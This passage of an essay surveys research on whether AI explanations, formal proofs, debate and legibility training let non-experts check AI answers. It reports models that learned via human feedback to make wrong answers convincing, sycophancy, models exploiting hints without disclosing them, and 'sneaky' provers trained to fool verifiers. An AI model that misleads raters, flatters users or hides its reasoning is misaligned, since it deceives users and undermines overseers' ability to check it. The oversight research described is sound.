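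Participants' own ratings differed from the system's by about 27 points out of 100 when the system was inaccurate, compared with 15 points when it was accurate, so they did notice something. The effect of the charts was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in how far people departed from inaccurate ratings. It also came from an exploratory analysis, and the paper reports a p-value below 0.001 although the test statistic gives about 0.007. It would be worth repeating the experiment before relying on this result. But there was no sign of the predicted benefit, even though the charts made people feel that they understood the system better.

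*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations that score highly for plausibility and clarity also help with decisions. A program predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and language models turned a numerical breakdown of each prediction into a short written explanation. The judges who used these explanations were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the results are at best suggestive about human users. The table compares the judges' accuracy when they saw only the numerical breakdown with their accuracy when they also saw the written explanation.

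| Task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how wrong the prediction is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Say how the prediction would change if the inputs did | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier cases | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable prediction | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable prediction | 30.0% | 15.0% |

In the third task, only the five earlier cases came with explanations. Each difference in the first three rows could be due to chance. The last two rows come from an experiment in which the researchers gave the program false data about earlier weeks, such as very low electricity use in winter. The written explanations described the resulting predictions as though nothing were wrong, and the judges spotted only half as many of these predictions.

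Lukassen and colleagues call this false reassurance. The explanations seem to have made the judges more willing to call *any* prediction reliable, rather than making it harder to tell good predictions from bad ones. In the last two rows, an explanation roughly tripled the odds that a judge would say "reliable", though the increase for good predictions could be due to chance. The judges' warnings became rarer but no less informative. If half of the predictions are reliable, a verdict of "reliable" should raise a user's confidence to 58% without explanations and to 54% with them. That loss is small on average, but a missed warning could seriously harm a user.

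The researchers also gave some judges an explanation written for a different prediction. Those judges were right about the size of the error 45.8% of the time, compared with 47.9% for judges given the correct explanation and 45.0% for those given none. The paper says that the mere presence of text made the judges more confident, but the evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. Average confidence was 3.90 out of 5 with the wrong explanation and 3.81 with none, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

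Knowing more about AI does not always make people harder to mislead. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested more than 200 people with persuasive explanations of wrong answers, and found the most misplaced trust among people who were younger, had less formal education, or already trusted AI highly. Trusting AI is different from being familiar with it, and *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared people with and without a background in AI. Everyone watched three robots take the same actions and explain them in different ways, one by showing the numbers behind each choice. Both groups put too much faith in the numbers, and people with an AI background were more inclined to do so. They could presumably imagine how an engineer would use such numbers, which may have made the numbers seem more informative than they were.

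### Rewarding answers that people approve of

Language models may also learn to give explanations that convince people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds they prefer. This rewards correct answers that people can recognise, but also mistakes that look correct to them.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. Raters approve 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its incorrect ones, so they approve 70% of its answers overall. Training then makes its explanations more fluent and confident without making its answers more accurate, and raters now approve 80% of the incorrect ones. Overall approval rises to 86%. To reach 86% with its original style, the model would have had to answer 92% of questions correctly, which may be much harder than learning a more convincing style.

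The user is worse off with the new style, because only 63% of the answers that raters approved are correct, compared with 77% in the original style. A developer who looked only at approval would think the model had improved.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people their answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. People had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and programming problems. After the training, the share of incorrect answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the texts and by 18 for the programs. The developers hadn't asked for misleading answers. People with more time might have caught more mistakes, but most users probably spend less than three minutes checking an answer.

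A related problem is sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. Young cites work by Sharma and others in which five AI assistants consistently shifted towards answers users had suggested. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users excessively. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. These ratings came from ordinary users, who often could not tell whether the model was right.

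Developers can avoid some of this by rewarding answers that pass an automatic test, such as code that runs correctly. Training then doesn't reward the model for convincing a rater. But such a test usually checks only the answer, so it does little to make the explanation sound or faithful. Chen and colleagues trained models to exploit hints by rewarding their answers, and the models almost never mentioned the hints.

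People can also deliberately make models persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive about politics also tended to make their claims less accurate. Their June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

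These results differ from those of Wen and colleagues, because a speaker can persuade people without misleading them, by using true claims and good arguments. But they make it harder to treat being persuaded as a sign of truth. Anyone with access to a persuasive model can now have the kind of well-prepared advocate that Levy warns about. Such advocates used to be expensive, so a listener could reasonably assume that nobody had hired one to argue about their dose or their lease.

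### Explanations that helped

Some explanations have helped people notice mistakes. Hunsicker and colleagues cite *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. In it, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a poor image classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. They showed its outputs to 27 students who had studied machine learning, and 10 of them trusted it. After seeing which parts of the images had affected the outputs, only 3 did.

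The students couldn't have checked the classifier's calculations, but they could see that a patch of snow isn't part of a wolf. The explanation gave them a fact about the system that they could assess, and that fact was a defeater for trusting it. The explanation also had to be faithful to how the classifier worked. If the tool had highlighted the animals' ears instead, the students would have had a seemingly good reason to trust a bad classifier.

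Explanations can also help when they make the answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments with 731 people who had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI system. Explanations could reduce how often people accepted wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow. People also accepted wrong answers less often when they could earn more for being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit because the explanations didn't make checking easy enough.

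This may be why the bar charts failed. Hunsicker's participants could have caught the mistakes by comparing five bars with the CV, but that may have been about as much work as rating the applicant without help, whereas a wrong turn in a maze is much easier to see. The charts may also have failed because they look scientific, or because any explanation makes a system seem competent. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

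If the second model had mentioned the nurse's note, the patient could easily have checked it by asking the nurse where the number came from.

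## Explanations built so that a weaker checker can test them

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding a factor of 8051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 attempts, but anyone who is told that 8051 is 83 times 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. That multiplication gives complete internal justification, whether the person who supplied the answer tried all 23 primes, noticed that 8051 is 90² − 7², or copied the factors from a book.

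The opposite answer can be much harder to check. 8053 is prime, but no pair of numbers will show this. The obvious way to confirm it is to divide by all 24 primes up to 89. (Mathematicians have quicker ways, but these take some number theory to follow.)

Some expert answers are easy to check once given, like the factors of 8051. If a tenant asks a language model whether she may keep a cat and it quotes a clause from her lease, she can look up the clause, just as a driver can tell whether her car starts after a repair. The claim that none of a patient's other medicines affects his dose is harder to check, because the checker must rule out each medicine, just as confirming that 8053 is prime means ruling out every possible factor. Forecasts are harder still, because nothing anyone can show a patient today will settle whether his cancer will return, so even a perfect explanation can only support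 a probability.

### When explanations improve decisions

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI explanation helps someone make a decision to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They were trying to explain why some experiments had found "complementary performance", in which a person and an AI system together do better than either alone, but most had not.

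Highlighting text helps a reader check some answers but not others. If a system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can see that the answer is right. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, which may say that the film was terrible. The second explanation may faithfully show what influenced the system, but the reader can't verify the answer from it alone.

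Even an inaccurate system can help when its explanations let people verify its answers. Suppose a system classifies 10% of images correctly, and its explanations always let people tell whether it is right. Someone who would classify 80% of images correctly on her own can accept the system's correct answers and classify the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 82%.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, the explanations did not allow verification and there was no complementary performance, meaning that people and AI together did not do better than either alone. In five, the explanations allowed verification and there was complementary performance. In the other three, there was complementary performance both with and without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations, and some of the classifications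 are debatable. For example, they count written arguments about a long document as unverifiable in one study, but conversations with a language model about such documents as verifiable in another.

Later experiments mostly fit their view. The bar charts that Hunsicker and colleagues tested didn't make a job applicant's rating much easier to check, and they didn't help. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si and colleagues (2023) had 80 people check factual claims using either a model's explanations or a search engine. The people given explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on wrong explanations. A model's own explanation is a much weaker check than a passage from an independent source.

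An answer that can be checked in principle may still take too much work to check in ten minutes. Anyone who can program can test a program by running it, yet people in the experiment by Wen and colleagues accepted more incorrect programs after the model had learned to please its raters. Explanations can also help without verifying anything, as when the students saw that a classifier was relying on snow instead of the huskies. Fok and Weld think this is rare because systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons. They add that a user who rejects an answer still has to find the right one.

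### Formal proof

A formal proof includes the steps that an ordinary mathematical proof leaves for specialists to fill in. Its author writes the statement and every step in an exact language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

A program can check a formal proof that is too long for most people to check by hand. Under the de Bruijn criterion, as *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes it, a small, independent program rechecks every proof, so trust rests on that program and on the statement being proved, "never on the model that produced the proof". In the proof assistant Lean, an author can still cheat by writing "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a missing step for now, or by adding an axiom that assumes the difficult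 part. Lean can expose both by listing every axiom a theorem depends on.

A bigger problem is that the kernel "only checks proofs, not statements", as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts it. Suppose someone claims to have proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If their file defines "prime" to mean "odd", the proof is easy, because every even number is the sum of 1 and an odd number. The kernel will accept the proof, and the theorem will still appear to be about primes. To find the mistake, the reader must check the definition.

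#### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model received roughly 4,000 problems. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports, citing the repository's notes, that about 42% of the main results have Lean formalisations. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

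Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Those 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total, but the true share with errors could be much higher, because mathematicians can't have had time to read most of them closely.

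At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals. It cites the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof.

Even experts have struggled to understand the prose. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Infobae that some of the texts were AI garbage and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. For such papers, a Lean proof may be the only good reason even a specialist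 has to believe the result.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. This matters much less for the results with Lean proofs, because a valid proof is just as valid after 3,000 failures. But a convincing prose proof is weaker evidence if the model failed on many other problems, just as a perfect score is less impressive if a thousand people were guessing.

#### What the kernel checked

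A Lean proof may not prove exactly what its manuscript claims. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection. The manuscript requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape built from points, edges and triangles), but the formal version omits this requirement. OpenAI discloses this omission in its documentation, which helps a reader who knows to look there.

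The written proof can also differ from the formal one when both reach the same conclusion. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

GPT-6 Astra was given an incorrect proof, which factorised $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked to write the argument in Lean. A reader can see the error by trying $x = 0$, where $p(x)$ is 1 but the product is −1. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the right factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean's acceptance of that proof is excellent justification for believing the theorem but none for believing the written argument, though someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the argument was sound.

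Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the proof that OpenAI announced in September for the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. One lemma in the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, but the closest result in the Lean code needs five. The researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

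The formal statement sometimes fails to match the claim in words. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translated 20 research papers into Lean. After Lean had accepted all the proofs, four experts compared 494 of the resulting statements with the papers and found that 21 (4.3%) did not match. People make such mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that its team wrote and reviewed 50 statements by hand, and that AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them.

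A reader could ask a language model to do the comparison. In LeanReviewBench, the best of six models, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of 197 cases correctly. Its reported scores imply that it caught 92 of the 110 mismatches and passed 71 of the 87 good matches. If it did equally well on translations like those in *Paper2Lean*, its approval would raise a reader's confidence in a match from 96% to 99%. If it reported a mismatch, the chance of a real one would be only 17%, because mismatches are rare. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, since the reference answers came largely from GPT-6 Astra, which is from the same company and may make the same mistakes. A person reviewed only the cases Astra was unsure about.

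#### What the novice gets from a formal proof

Formal proof greatly reduces how much a person has to read. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured the Lean files for an earlier set of results, which OpenAI announced in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The statements a reader would have to compare with the claims made up only 0.263% of the text. But they relied on 218 definitions written for the project, any of which could be wrong in the way "prime" was in the Goldbach example. According to OpenAI's records, no human expert in the relevant fields had checked this part.

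Such a check can be done well. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a formalisation for which a coauthor of the original mathematical paper helped to compare the main theorem and all its definitions with what the paper meant. A novice who couldn't make that comparison herself can still find out whether such an expert has looked at the statement.

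She can also run the kernel on her own computer. This gives her external justification, because she hasn't assessed the proof, only learned that a reliable program accepts it. She trusts that the kernel works and that the statement means what its author says. A mathematician who reads the statement and its definitions has internal justification for believing that it means what its author says, but she too relies on the kernel to check the proof. Their trust in the kernel differs from trust in an opaque AI system, because people understand how the kernel works and can take responsibility for it.

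The novice is in a much weaker position when a developer doesn't release the proof. OpenAI said in October that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang-Mills theory. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the proof is released, outsiders have only the company's word and whatever the committee tells them.

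Formal proof could have helped the patient whose physician left out the premise that the drug leaves the body only through the kidneys. Lean would not have accepted 70 mg as a consequence of her other premises, so she would have had to state the missing one. The patient would then have known to ask whether it was true, though he couldn't have judged that himself. Formal proof can't show that a drug dose is right, because it can't establish premises about kidneys and livers.

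### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person who knows less than they do chooses one of the answers. Proponents hope that an argument is easier to judge when an equally capable opponent is looking for mistakes in it.

Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The questions were about long stories that the judges had not read. In each debate, one debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and both could show the judge short quotations from the story. In the comparison condition, consultancy, a judge questioned one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

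In the debates, 46% of the mistakes came from errors by the honest debater, which should become rarer as debaters improve. In the consultancies, 52% came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, which more skilled consultants would presumably do better.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw no arguments. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Both sides had equal skill and the judges could see real quotations, which may explain why the result seems to contradict Levy's warning that a coached advocate will beat a real expert. Without these conditions, debate can fail. It did not help in an earlier experiment by Parrish and colleagues (2022), *Single-Turn Debate Does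 Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, in which people read only one round of arguments.

The judges in these experiments lacked access to a text they could have understood. Readers need no special training to understand a quotation from a story, but the patient may not understand one from a pharmacology journal. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. But on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where debaters had no hidden text to quote, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

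In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on judges who already had opinions. On claims about Covid, judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single AI adviser. The gain was about 15 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 5 for sceptics. So debate helped the sceptics, who most needed it, less than it helped the others, much as Brennan predicted for Anderson's criteria.

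How far a judge's verdict should change a novice's mind depends on how reliable the expert or system already is. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and the judge is right 84% of the time, her verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 5, which is useful when the experts are as unreliable as those in the experiment. But if a system is right 95% of the time, and the judge errs equally often whether or not the system is right, its answer still has a 78% chance of being correct after she decides against it. A novice who overruled such a system whenever it lost a debate would usually be wrong.

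#### Obfuscated arguments

When an argument is too long to judge as a whole, a debater can divide it into smaller claims, and the opponent can choose one to dispute. They keep dividing the disputed claim in this way until they reach one simple enough for the judge to check. If each claim has ten parts, they need only six rounds to get from a million simple claims to one.

Debate works only if the honest debater can find the flaw in an argument. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Barnes describes arguments that contain a flaw, though neither debater knows where it is.

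Suppose a debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. He divides all the possible factors up to its square root into a million ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. In fact, the number is the product of two 300-digit primes, so exactly one of his million claims is false. A quick test shows his opponent that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method would find them in a reasonable time. She therefore has only a one in a million chance of disputing the right range. The dishonest debater doesn't know which range it is either.

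She could win this debate by showing the judge the quick test, but many disputes have no such shortcut. In those, she can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the judge can't rely on the result. If the judge accepts her claim, a dishonest debater can say the same about any long, sound argument. If the judge rejects it, dishonest debaters can win by making their arguments long enough.

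*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a partial solution. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the debate continues on that claim. The paper proves that an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent, provided that the argument is stable, meaning that very small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. The argument about the 600-digit number isn't stable, because lowering each claim's probability from 1 to 0.999999 makes it likely that at least one of them is false. The result therefore covers only some long arguments, and it is a theorem about idealised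 debaters, not an experiment with patients or tenants.

A debate gives the judge partly internal and partly external justification. If a debater quotes a passage that answers the question, the judge assesses its content herself. But she trusts that the quotation is genuine and that the opponent would have pointed out any important omission. When she can't assess the arguments and sides with whoever seems to have the better replies, her justification is entirely external, like that of the patient who watches Adams and Baker argue.

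### Training for legibility

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with grade-school mathematics problems. Training a model only to get the right answers had made its solutions harder for people to follow, so they used a game with three roles:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
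2. A larger model, the "helpful" prover, learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

They then retrain the verifier on the new solutions and repeat the process. The sneaky prover is meant to stop the helpful one from merely learning what the verifier scores highly. Training on more deceptive solutions makes the verifier better at rejecting them, so a solution has to be easier to check to pass.

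The helpful prover became more accurate, and the verifier became harder to fool. People who had limited time and had taken no part in the training also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. This is the most interesting result for novices, because it suggests that a small model can take a person's place in training a larger model to explain its solutions.

The helpful prover, however, ended up less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what users do with the solutions they reject. Suppose an ordinary model is right 90% of the time, but users can't tell its good solutions from its bad ones. A more legible model is right 85% of the time, and users accept 90% of its correct solutions and 30% of its incorrect ones. They will accept 81% of its solutions, and 94% of those will be right. Users are better off with the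 legible model if they can take the rest to an expert, but with the ordinary one if they have to act on every answer.

A developer might avoid some of the loss in accuracy by training one model to find answers and another to rewrite the solutions in a form that is easy to check. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends the method by letting the verifier exchange messages with one or more provers instead of judging a finished solution, so it can ask about a step it doubts. Hammond and Adam-Day tested this on a puzzle about networks and on finding faults in computer code.

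Legibility training comes closest to giving a novice internal justification, since she reads the solution and judges it herself. But the people in the experiment could all do arithmetic. Clearer writing can help a reader find a mistake she is able to recognise, but if she doesn't know the standard dose of a drug, it won't help her judge whether 2 mg per kg is correct.

A reader also has to trust that the developer gave her the right model. As training went on, people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method that produced clearer solutions also produced more convincing mistakes. If she doesn't know which prover wrote a solution, she can't take its clarity as a sign that it is correct.
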